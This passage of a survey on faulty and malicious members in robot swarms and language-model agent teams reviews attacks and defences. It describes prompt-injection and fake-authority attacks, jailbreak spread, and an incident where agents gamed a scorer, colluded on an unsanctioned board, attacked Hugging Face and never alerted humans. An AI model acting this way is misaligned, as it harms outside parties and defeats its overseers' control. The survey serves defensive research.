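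Robots can instead compare a neighbour's behaviour with that of the majority. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) reports that simulated robots using such a method found faulty ones quickly and raised few false alarms. The recordings used to train an anomaly detector can become outdated when the environment changes, but a comparison with the majority adjusts automatically. If the floor becomes slippery, for example, every robot slows down and none looks unusual. However, a robot scouting alone looks faulty even when its work is useful, and if most robots develop the same fault, the healthy ones look abnormal.

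In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Millard detects faults without comparing each robot with the majority. Each robot runs a small simulation of its surroundings to predict what its neighbours should do, and treats a large difference between the prediction and their observed behaviour as a fault. This method could recognise a scout as healthy, provided that the observer knows the scout's program and sees roughly what the scout sees.

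All these methods act only after something has gone wrong. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues that many faults develop gradually and that a swarm should deal with them before they interfere with its work. In almost all the cases tested, this did at least as well as reacting to failures.

### One robot that poses as many

Filters such as W-MSR, which drops extreme values before averaging, tolerate up to $f$ liars. In practice this limit applies to identities, and one robot can invent as many as it likes, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a drone provides a radio link for robots on the ground and hovers at the average of their reported positions along a road. Four honest robots report positions that average 10 metres. A fifth robot that falsely reports 60 metres moves the drone to 20 metres. If the liar also poses as five more robots at 60 metres, the drone moves to 40 metres.

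All of a robot's messages come from the same antenna, even if it invents names and positions. Radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by reflection from walls and other objects, so the pattern of directions from which a signal arrives depends on where the sender is. If the signals from six supposed robots arrive in nearly the same pattern, they probably come from one robot. In the example, a drone that ignored all six would return to 10 metres.

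Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, developed a defence of this kind that runs on commercial Wi-Fi radios. They prove limits on how far false identities can disrupt a broad class of tasks in which robots position themselves to cover an area or serve clients. In tests with real quadrotors and wheeled ground robots, they detected over 96% of the false identities. If 4% escape detection, an attacker that invents 50 can still expect to get two past the check.

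Earlier radio methods need bulky equipment with several antennas, according to *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019). Its method, ScatterID, instead attaches small tags to a robot. The tags reflect an incoming signal in turn, which creates extra paths and gives the robot more information about the sender's location.

Radio signals are noisy, so this kind of evidence gives only probabilities. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) claims that digital signatures give a firm guarantee when an attacker copies an existing robot's identity. All the copies carry the same signature, so the other robots can treat them as one robot. The robots then need a secure way to distribute cryptographic keys, a requirement that Gil and colleagues set out to avoid.

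### Agreement when most members lie

W-MSR judges a value by comparing it with other values, so it fails when liars are too numerous. Radio evidence doesn't depend on what anyone reports, and a majority of liars cannot outvote it. Yemini and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, build a method of agreement on this difference. Each time robot $i$ hears from robot $j$, it gets a trust score $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Single scores are unreliable, but they average more than one half for honest robots and less than one half for malicious ones. Robot $i$ adds them up,

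$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

and includes $j$'s value in its average only while the total is not negative.

If the scores average 0.8 for honest robots and 0.2 for malicious ones, and their errors are independent, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour after 50 scores is at most $e^{-9}$, or about 0.01%. Four honest robots holding 10, 12, 14 and 16 could then ignore six malicious robots that all send 100, and settle on the correct average of 13.

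Mistakes made before the trust scores become reliable can cause lasting error. If all four honest robots trust one liar for a single round, they move to 30.4 and stay there even after they reject the liar. The robots can reduce this risk by collecting scores for longer before they start averaging. Yemini and colleagues prove a limit on the total error, even when the number of malicious robots exceeds half of the network's connectivity. Without trust scores, that many malicious robots could move the result anywhere.

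This is a theoretical result, and it depends heavily on the scores. If a metal wall makes an honest robot's signal look false every time, taking more measurements only repeats the mistake. The method is also slow to detect a robot that is hijacked later. After 100 honest scores averaging 0.8, it takes about 100 scores averaging 0.2 to bring the total back to zero. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) studies trust-based agreement when attacks vary randomly over time.

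Resilient flocking applies these ideas to moving groups. Robots in a flock repeatedly average their direction and speed with those of their neighbours, so a robot that never adjusts its direction can gradually turn the whole flock. The honest robots can use W-MSR, but its guarantee requires enough links between them, and the links change as they move. A flock that goes through a corridor in single file may lose too many. The robots therefore have to plan movements that keep enough links and still reach their destination. Even then, a hostile robot can block the way or lure others off, as one did to a real e-puck in the test of Adversarial Minority Influence.

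### Making robots stake tokens on their reports

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a way to make false reports costly using tokens. The robots drive around a floor of black and white tiles, estimate what share is white and combine their estimates. They store their reports in a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and that the swarm adds to by majority agreement. A program in the blockchain, called a smart contract, collects the reports and manages the tokens.

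Sending a report costs 40 tokens. In a swarm of $N$ robots, the contract averages the first $N$ reports to get the swarm's estimate. After each further $N$ reports, it rejects any that differ from the current estimate by more than 20 percentage points and averages the rest to get a new estimate. Robots whose reports it accepts get their 40 tokens back and split the tokens from the rejected reports. If it rejects three of 16 reports, for example, each of the 13 accepted senders gains about 9 tokens. Every robot also receives 20 tokens when the record reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 blocks and so on. These payments let every robot take part at the beginning, but they soon become too rare to fund a robot whose reports keep being rejected.

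Strobel and colleagues tested up to 24 real robots, with five runs per setting, and up to 120 simulated ones. The true share of white tiles was 25%, and in most tests the compromised robots always reported 0%. With 24 honest robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine of the 24 compromised, the median error stayed below 2.2 points for both real and simulated robots, though the swarm took longer to agree. When a quarter of the robots were compromised, a plain average of all reports was off by more than 6.5 points. In simulation, increasing the swarm from eight to 120 robots at the same density less than doubled the time to agree.

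The plain average is easy to beat because it includes every false report. A comparison with a median, or with the same rejection rule without tokens, would show how much the token economy contributes.

The published rules also don't fully explain the result. If six of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report exactly 25%, the first average is 18.75%. A report of 0% is within 20 points of that estimate, so the contract should accept it and reward the sender. In the experiments, however, the compromised robots lost their influence, so the program presumably contains something the description omits.

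A cleverer liar could stay just inside the limit. Suppose a quarter of the robots always report 20 points more than the current estimate $x$, while the others report 25%. The estimate settles where

$$x = 0.75 \times 25 + 0.25\,(x + 20),$$

which gives about 31.7%. The error of 6.7 points is about as large as that of the undefended average, and the liars keep earning tokens. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack but expect limited harm from it. They suggest that robots commit to their reports before they see anyone else's. That would not stop this version, because the liar needs only the estimate from the previous round.

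Honest robots can also do poorly. In one simulated run, two honest robots sent inaccurate reports before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

The computing load was manageable. In an hour-long test with eight real robots, the blockchain software raised average processor use from about 5% to 31% and memory use from about 25% to at most 41%. In simulation, the blockchain for 120 robots grew to 73.6 megabytes in ten hours, and communication used less than 1% of the available bandwidth. Delay is a more serious limitation, because the robots added at most one new block every 15 seconds, which is far too slow for steering or avoiding collisions.

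The record is trustworthy only while most of the robots are honest. The tests also used a closed swarm with a fixed list of members, so no robot could invent extra identities. If robots from different owners can join and leave, someone has to decide which ones to admit, and Strobel and colleagues suggest that existing members could vote or vouch for newcomers. Robots in an open swarm may also have competing interests without being faulty or hostile. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) proposes a market in which such robots buy and sell information through a blockchain, which makes cooperation profitable.

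## What one bad member does to a team of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT-4o reads text, decides what to do next, and writes a reply or uses a tool such as a web search. Developers make a team by giving several agents different written instructions, for example to plan a program, write it or test it. The agents cooperate by sending one another text. They have rarely trained together, and often they are all copies of the same model.

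A false statement can spread in more ways through a team of language-model agents than through a StarCraft team. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can forward a message, summarise it or store it in a shared memory. A false claim can therefore reach an agent long after the member that made it has left, with no sign of where it came from. Members also have different permissions, so an agent that can only read web pages may pass a planted instruction to one that can make payments.

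### Chains, open discussions and hierarchies

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), presented at ICML in 2025, Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty member into teams of three kinds. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In an all-to-all team, every agent talks with every other. In a hierarchy, one agent directs or judges the rest, who may also talk among themselves.

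Two existing systems represented each arrangement. MetaGPT and Self-collaboration are chains modelled on software teams. The all-to-all systems are Camel, which pairs a "user" agent with an assistant, and SPP, in which one model plays two to five characters. The hierarchies are MAD, in which two agents debate and a third judges, and AgentVerse, in which four agents plan, solve and criticise. The faulty member was always one that did the main work, such as the coder or a debater, and its teammates were not told about the fault.

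The teams wrote 164 short Python programs, answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 sentences and judged 80 pairs of chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 100.

Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to identify the agent's job, list ways to get it wrong that teammates would miss, and add them to the agent's instructions. AutoInject leaves the instructions unchanged and alters the messages the agent sends. It selects each message with probability $P_m$ and replaces a share $P_e$ of its lines or sentences with wrong ones. In the main tests $P_m$ was 1 and $P_e$ was 0.2, so about a fifth of every message was wrong. AutoInject gives much better control over the error rate. When they used AutoTransform to ask a GPT-3.5 agent for errors in 20% of its lines of code, it averaged 1.6%.

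The table gives average scores over the four tasks.

| Model and fault | Chain | All-to-all | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
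| Average loss | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the average losses as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. They equal about 39%, 17% and 9% of the healthy teams' scores. Losses were 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic and about 5 in the other two tasks.

With rewritten instructions, the GPT-4o chains scored lower than the GPT-3.5 chains even though GPT-4o is the better model, probably because it was better at following instructions to make errors that nobody would notice. Both models are now old, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current teams.

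One healthy agent working alone scored 48.0 with GPT-3.5 and 60.5 with GPT-4o. The chains with a faulty member therefore scored lower than a single healthy agent, while the hierarchies with a faulty member scored close to it or higher.

### Is it the hierarchy that helps?

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same problem. If they are right, the benefit comes from having a second worker, and a hierarchy is one way to provide that. The individual systems' programming scores, all with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, support this explanation.

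| System | Arrangement | No fault | Code runs but is wrong | Broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | All-to-all | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | All-to-all | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchy | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

When the altered code ran but did the wrong thing, AgentVerse, a hierarchy, and MetaGPT, a chain, each lost 23.2 points. MAD lost only 8.5. Its judge always has an answer from an honest debater, whereas the tester in a chain has only the faulty coder's program. Testing a chain with two coders would show how much of MAD's advantage comes from having a second worker.

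The labels for team structure are also loose. Huang and colleagues class Camel as all-to-all, but its user agent instructs the assistant, and elsewhere they describe the user agent as higher-level. They made a cleaner comparison with two teams of four on the arithmetic questions. The score of a team with one leader and three workers fell from 36 to 30 with rewritten instructions and to 28 with altered messages. An all-to-all team's score fell from 28 to 20 and 16. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so the leader's team lost three and four answers and the all-to-all team lost four and six, which favours the hierarchy only slightly.

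A hierarchy is also vulnerable to faulty agents at the top, which the main tests did not include. AgentVerse scored 16 on the arithmetic questions with rewritten instructions for its solver. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14, while adding a faulty planner lowered it to 2. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

### Errors that teammates notice

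A few errors in each of many messages can do more harm than many errors in each of a few messages. In programming, raising the share of faulty messages from 20% to 60% lowered the average score from 60.6 to 47.5. Keeping that share at 20% and raising the share of wrong lines in each faulty message from 20% to 60% lowered the score only to 53.8. Three of the six systems did better with 60% of the lines wrong than with 40%, because teammates noticed the errors and asked for corrections. But when every message was faulty, scores fell sharply as the errors per message increased.

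Broken syntax barely reduced Self-collaboration's performance because the system runs code through a compiler, which does not depend on any agent's judgement. MAD performed better with broken syntax than with no fault. Huang and colleagues found that an obvious mistake can prompt a rewrite that also removes an older, unnoticed one.

A false comment could also hide an error. The agents rejected a piece of wrong code when it had no comment, but accepted it when someone added a comment that the bug had been fixed. All six systems were vulnerable to this. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, so the agents were relying on a teammate's claim about code they could have checked themselves.

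### Failures that need a group

A team can also do harm while its members follow instructions. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 300 attacks on teams of four agents that work in news, education, finance, healthcare or law. They tested ten models in teams with a central coordinator, teams that take turns in a fixed order, and teams whose members choose who acts next.

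Half of the six attack types require no compromised member. An attacker can add a harmful instruction to the user's request, attribute the request to someone in authority, or plant an instruction in material that an agent reads through a tool. The added text can be as short as a phrase claiming that an administrator asked for the work. The other attacks change the instructions of one or more members, which then produce nonsense, collude, or contradict each other until the task stalls. (Kavathekar and colleagues call the agent that produces nonsense "Byzantine", a much narrower use of the word than in distributed computing.)

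The paper concludes that the teams were highly vulnerable. But each attack type has only 50 cases, so small differences between models or arrangements could be due to chance. Single agents also obey planted instructions, so a team's failure does not show that teamwork caused it.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these teams, recommends removing the link between the agents to test whether their interaction contributes to a failure. If the failure stays about the same, the team inherited a weakness of its members. If it shrinks, interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, interaction created it. Some failures, such as collusion or a rigged vote, cannot be defined for a single agent.

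Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test. A lone GPT-3.5 agent lost 26.4 points when its instructions were rewritten and 16.3 when its output was altered. The hierarchies lost 6.4 and 4.9, so teammates offset most of the harm. The chains lost 17.4 points in both cases, so they did no better than a lone agent when output was altered.

Yang and colleagues also describe failures that do depend on the group. Harmless fragments from different agents can become harmful when someone combines them, and true reports can lead a group to a false belief. Suppose several agents inspect a bridge, and a compromised coordinator forwards only their reports of cracks. The group may close a sound bridge, and a filter for false messages would not catch the problem because every message the group received was true.

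Voting among copies of one model is another weak point. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when they always make the same mistakes. A limit $f$ on the number of compromised members gives no protection if one misleading document can fool every copy.

Harmful behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. The title of the 2024 paper *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, claims that a single image can make a million agents ignore their safety rules, with exponentially fast spread. Huang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that malicious behaviour can spread through agents' interactions and stored memories. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, for example, one affected agent would become more than a million in 20 rounds. Real spread depends on which agents communicate and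 what they remember.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR investigators and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

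OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR estimates that one internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards.

Some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. One of these agents posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

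Shared discoveries seem to have influenced the agents more than direct orders did. METR followed 533 agents that were already on the board before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough and another reproduced it. METR also classified the reasons, sometimes more than one each, that 100 agents gave when they joined. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

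Agents also influenced one another through orders. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit agreed and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own result was already worthless and that the experiment would help hundreds. In its written reasoning, the recruit came to agree, though METR could not confirm that it went ahead.

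Agents rarely restrained one another. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

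The agents also shared a false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents had all drawn the same conclusion from a paper about the benchmark, and at least one passed it on to a newcomer. Because the agents were nearly identical, agreement among so many of them was poor evidence that the belief was true.

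These findings have limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and warns that its analysis contained errors. METR also studied only agents that had used the board. Comparing them with agents that had the same tasks but never found the board would show more clearly how much the messages changed behaviour.

### Why this was not one bad member

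OpenAI had not set these agents up as a team. Many were already trying to cheat when they found the board, so no saboteur turned an honest group against its task. The agent that founded the board was probably not essential, since others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar problems, so it is not surprising that several had the same idea.

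Interaction still mattered. METR believes the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents could not have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the rest. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the board amplified a tendency the agents already had.

By OpenAI's standards, most of the active group was compromised, so this case doesn't fit the usual division between a compromised agent and its honest teammates. A detector that compares each member with the majority would have flagged the agent that refused to take part, and a vote would have approved the attack.

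### What carries over from reinforcement learning

In both kinds of team, the harm a faulty member does depends partly on how easily others can take over its work. MAD's honest debater can supply an answer when its partner fails, just as a healthy agent in the two-button task can touch both buttons.

Honest agents that have not been trained to handle a bad teammate are a smaller problem in language-model teams than in StarCraft teams. StarCraft units cannot discuss a partner's failure. Language models have learned from a great deal of text, including code, and can recognise some errors and ask for a correction without special training. They are still too trusting when an error is subtle or a teammate vouches for it.

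Receivers in reinforcement-learning teams believe messages because senders never lied in training, whereas the assistant in Camel follows the user agent because it is instructed to. A developer can change those instructions without retraining any agent. But this difference may be shrinking. One researcher told METR that the agents in the July incident had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took up one another's requests so readily. METR did not investigate this. Training agents together on tasks where every partner is honest may recreate the weakness found in reinforcement-learning teams.

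The teams that Huang and colleagues tested had no mixing network and did not learn from a shared reward, so QMIX's errors in estimating the team's future reward have no direct counterpart in them. A shared network is more likely to be a weakness in both reinforcement-learning and language-model teams, though it is still a conjecture that sharing one makes reinforcement-learning teams easier to attack. The July agents' common mistake shows how copies of a model can go wrong together, but it does not show that a mixed team would have done better. Each of Huang and colleagues' teams used a single model, so their study did not test this.

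A team of language-model agents writing a program can fix a faulty version before anyone runs it, whereas a StarCraft team can't recover a dead unit during the battle. The agents lose this advantage when they use tools to send money, delete files or break into someone else's systems.

The measured losses also can't be compared directly, because the worst attackers in StarCraft trained against the team they were trying to defeat, while none of Huang and colleagues' faulty agents learned from how its teammates responded. The hierarchies' average loss of 5.5 points therefore shows how well they cope with a faulty worker, and an attacker trained against the same team could do more damage.

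## Defences for teams of language-model agents

Most defences for teams of language-model agents involve rewriting the agents' instructions, adding members or changing who reads whose messages. A developer can make any of these changes without retraining a model.

### Choosing the links between agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, look for team layouts that withstand random failures. Their 10 to 20 agents answer a question, revise their answers after reading those of the agents linked to them, and finally vote. In each round, every agent has a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy, its score is

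$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\, dp .$$

Zhou and colleagues call this resilience, but it is closer to robustness because the failures continue throughout. Dividing by the healthy team's accuracy can also favour a worse team. A team that is right 40% of the time at every $p$ scores 1, while one whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% scores only 0.78.

Testing one layout can take hours, so a small network was trained to predict whether a layout would answer a particular question correctly. Its predictions were right 86% of the time and served as the reward for training a language model to write new layouts. Another model then rewrote each agent's instructions, using cases in which neighbours had corrected or misled that agent.

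ResMAS beat the best of four other methods in all 27 comparisons, by 0.027 on average. On maths problems with ten agents and ten links, it scored 0.813, compared with 0.785 for a random layout with instructions from a general-purpose optimiser and 0.490 for a method that optimised only the layout. Optimising the instructions seems to have mattered more on this task than optimising the layout.

Voting handles random failures easily because random wrong answers seldom match. In these tests, more links between agents generally helped, since correct answers could spread further.

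### Cutting off suspected members

Links between agents also spread an attacker's claims. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put agents that spread misinformation into teams answering commonsense questions. With DeepSeek-V3, about 24% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start. After three rounds of discussion, this rose to 55% in teams linked in a chain and 76% in randomly linked teams.

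G-Safeguard checks the team after each round. It converts each agent's text and each message into a vector, and a graph neural network combines these to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised. The system then removes the outgoing links of suspected agents. Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled.

With this defence, the DeepSeek figures after three rounds were 31% in the chain and 32% in the random team. It therefore stopped most of the spread but did not correct the original errors. After training on teams of eight, the defence also reduced the share of bad answers from 51% to 12% in a team of 65.

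In one set of tests, where the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard raised the share of bad answers in all four arrangements, by 3 to 8 points. It may have cut off honest agents that were correcting the others, much as cutting links between traffic lights did harm when the detector was barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report that the network usually recognised attackers with over 75% accuracy, but this doesn't show how many honest agents lost their links, and most alarms can be false when attacks are rare.

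G-Safeguard acknowledges that some agents are already compromised by the time its defence acts. Yang and colleagues note more generally that stopping an attack from spreading does not repair the memories, files or permissions it has already changed.

### Checking and replacing members

Huang and colleagues tested two ways to check the messages agents send each other. The "challenger" method changes every agent's instructions so that it can challenge the messages it receives. The "inspector" is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Together, they recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent in Self-collaboration and Camel, two of the more vulnerable systems. The combination did much worse in a later study with harsher faults.

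*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) adds a way to replace a failing member. A proxy program intercepts each agent's messages and checks the work against criteria for the agent's role, written from the viewpoint of the teammates that depend on that agent. If the work falls short, the proxy asks for another attempt. If the agent keeps failing or stops responding, a separate agent creates a replacement with revised instructions.

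Lee and colleagues tested both defences on two software tasks, a tool-use benchmark, and a set of graduate-level science questions. They shut agents down at random, scrambled the words of their instructions, scrambled their messages, or did all three. These are the average accuracies over the four benchmarks.

| Disturbance | Challenger and inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 58.8% |
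| Agents shut down | 15.1% | 54.2% |
| Instructions scrambled | 26.2% | 51.8% |
| Messages scrambled | 32.7% | 53.0% |
| All three | 5.4% | 50.3% |

The comparison is unfair to Huang and colleagues' method when agents shut down, because an inspector can correct a bad message but cannot replace a missing agent. Scrambled messages are closer to the problem the method was designed for, and MA-Mesh was still 20 points ahead there.

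In a test on one software task under all three disturbances, MA-Mesh scored 49.8%. Its score fell to 17.6% without the checks by teammates and to 4.1% without replacement. MA-Mesh cost $0.17 to run, compared with $0.20 for the challenger and inspector.

Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the replacing agent never fail. They report the share of affected agents that MA-Mesh detected, which doesn't count healthy agents replaced by mistake. A replacement that runs on the same model may repeat its predecessor's error if the error came from the model rather than from a crash or damaged instructions.

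### Training attackers and defenders together

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrain the models. They first use about 4,000 examples to teach attacker models to write prompts that get around safety rules. Attackers and defenders then train together by reinforcement learning. The attackers earn reward when the team produces harmful output, and the defenders earn it for safe output and correct work. The training judges each agent's result against the average for its own side.

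The tests used teams of three agents. In the results below, each agent ran a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The attacks gave one member a malicious personality, inserted harmful prompts into messages, or altered the user's request. The table shows how often the team's final output was harmful, averaged over seven tests for each arrangement.

| Defence | Chain | Tree | Every agent linked |
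|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Challenger | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| Inspector | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |

An inspector gave most of the protection without any training. It may have done well because openly harmful text is easier to recognise than a subtle programming error. The challenger instructions sometimes made things worse, raising harmful outputs from 16.8% to 38.6% in the tree with one malicious member.

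A team's final output can be safe even when some of its agents behaved unsafely along the way. In a chain with one malicious member, the AdvEvo-MARL team produced harmful output in 1% of cases and the team with the inspector in 2%. However, 19.1% of the agents in the AdvEvo-MARL team behaved unsafely at some point, compared with 2.7% in the team with the inspector. This matters if agents can send money or delete files before the team gives its answer.

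These percentages cannot be compared with those for G-Safeguard, although both papers call their measure "attack success rate". Wang and colleagues count agents that behave badly, while Pan and colleagues count harmful final outputs. Yang and colleagues found the same problem across the benchmarks they reviewed.

Pan and colleagues trained one team against attackers that adapted during training and another against a fixed pool of attacks, then tested both on three fixed attacks. When the test gave one member a malicious personality, attacks succeeded 12% less often against the team trained with adapting attackers. The difference was marginal in the other two tests.

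None of the other defences faced an attacker trained against the finished team in their main tests either. ResMAS faced random failures, and the attacks on G-Safeguard did not adapt to its detector. Lee and colleagues inserted malicious text into instructions and outputs, but they do not describe an attacker that learned to get past the proxies. In their tests, MA-Mesh averaged 52.5% on the two software tasks, compared with 7.5% for the challenger and inspector. In reinforcement-learning teams, message filters helped less when researchers retrained the liar against them, so the results for language-model teams may also overstate how well the defences work.

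### Six malicious members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that teams of language-model agents keep working when six of seven members are malicious. They present this as going beyond the classical bound, which says that a team needs at least $3f+1$ members to reach agreement when $f$ of them are traitors.

Zheng and colleagues tested something closer to one strong agent working with six weaker ones than a team with malicious members. In their first experiment, the "honest" agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the six "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5. The published prompts contain instructions to be a helpful assistant and, for maths, to solve the problem step by step. Each task had only ten questions, which they chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

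The teams' final answers to the maths questions were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the arrangement. But 63% to 71% of the agents' initial answers, or at least 44 of 70, were already right. Even if the strong agent got all ten questions right, the six weak agents must have given at least 34 correct answers out of 60. They therefore helped the team more than half the time, which a saboteur would not do.

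A maths problem is also easier than the generals' problem because an agent can check the answer itself. If six teammates say that 17 times 3 is 41, an honest agent can do the multiplication and ignore them. A lieutenant cannot check what the commander told someone else, and an agent may be unable to verify a teammate's sensor reading. The bound applies to cases like these, where true and false reports can look identical.

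If six of seven generals are traitors, agreement is trivial because the one loyal general has no other loyal general to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues instead measure whether the team's answer is correct.

The CP-WBFT method gives more influence to confident agents. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. When agents stated their own confidence, teams got 90% to 100% of the maths questions right, but only 20% to 40% of a set of safety questions.

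A second version estimates confidence from each model's internal activations, using a classifier trained to recognise correct answers. It chose the right answer every time on both tasks. In that experiment, one in seven initial answers was correct, so the classifier seems to have reliably identified the one strong agent. The result is useful, but the method requires trustworthy access to the internals of every member, including the compromised ones.

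By the published rules, a single malicious agent could defeat the version that relies on stated confidence by overstating its own. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so one agent that reports a confidence of 1.00 can beat six honest agents that report 0.95. If all seven are linked, the honest agents will adopt the malicious agent's answer before the final choice.

### Why copies make a weak jury

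How much a vote among copies of one model helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$ when their errors are independent, and 0.1 when they always err together. Real teams probably fall somewhere between. Suppose the voters behave as one on a share $\rho$ of questions and independently on the rest, and are still each wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The majority's error rate is then

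$$0.1\rho + 0.028(1-\rho),$$

or 6.4% when $\rho$ is one half. With nine voters it would still be about 5%, because extra votes cannot remove the errors they all share.

Yang and colleagues say that agents' errors may be correlated because the agents share models, prompts and sources of evidence, but they give no rates. In an extreme case, the second experiment of Zheng and colleagues, only one in seven initial answers was correct, so the six copies of Llama 3 apparently all failed on every question. This shows that copies can share errors, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because Zheng and colleagues picked questions that weak models tend to get wrong.

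Discussion can also make agents' errors depend on one another, even when the agents start with different answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a final majority vote fell below 50% accuracy in some well-connected teams without a defence, although most agents had been right before the discussion. Voting before anyone reads a teammate's answer would prevent this, but it would also prevent honest corrections.

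Using a different model for checking might reduce shared errors, and MA-Mesh weakly supports this. With scrambled messages on one software task, accuracy was 67.9% when the agents and their proxies all ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Changing only the proxies raised it to 79.1% with o4-mini, from the same developer, and to 85.8% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With scrambled instructions, however, o4-mini did slightly better than Gemini. The two replacement models are also reasoning models, so they may simply be better checkers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare equally accurate checkers, some from the agents' own model family and some from others, and count how often each misses the agents' mistakes.
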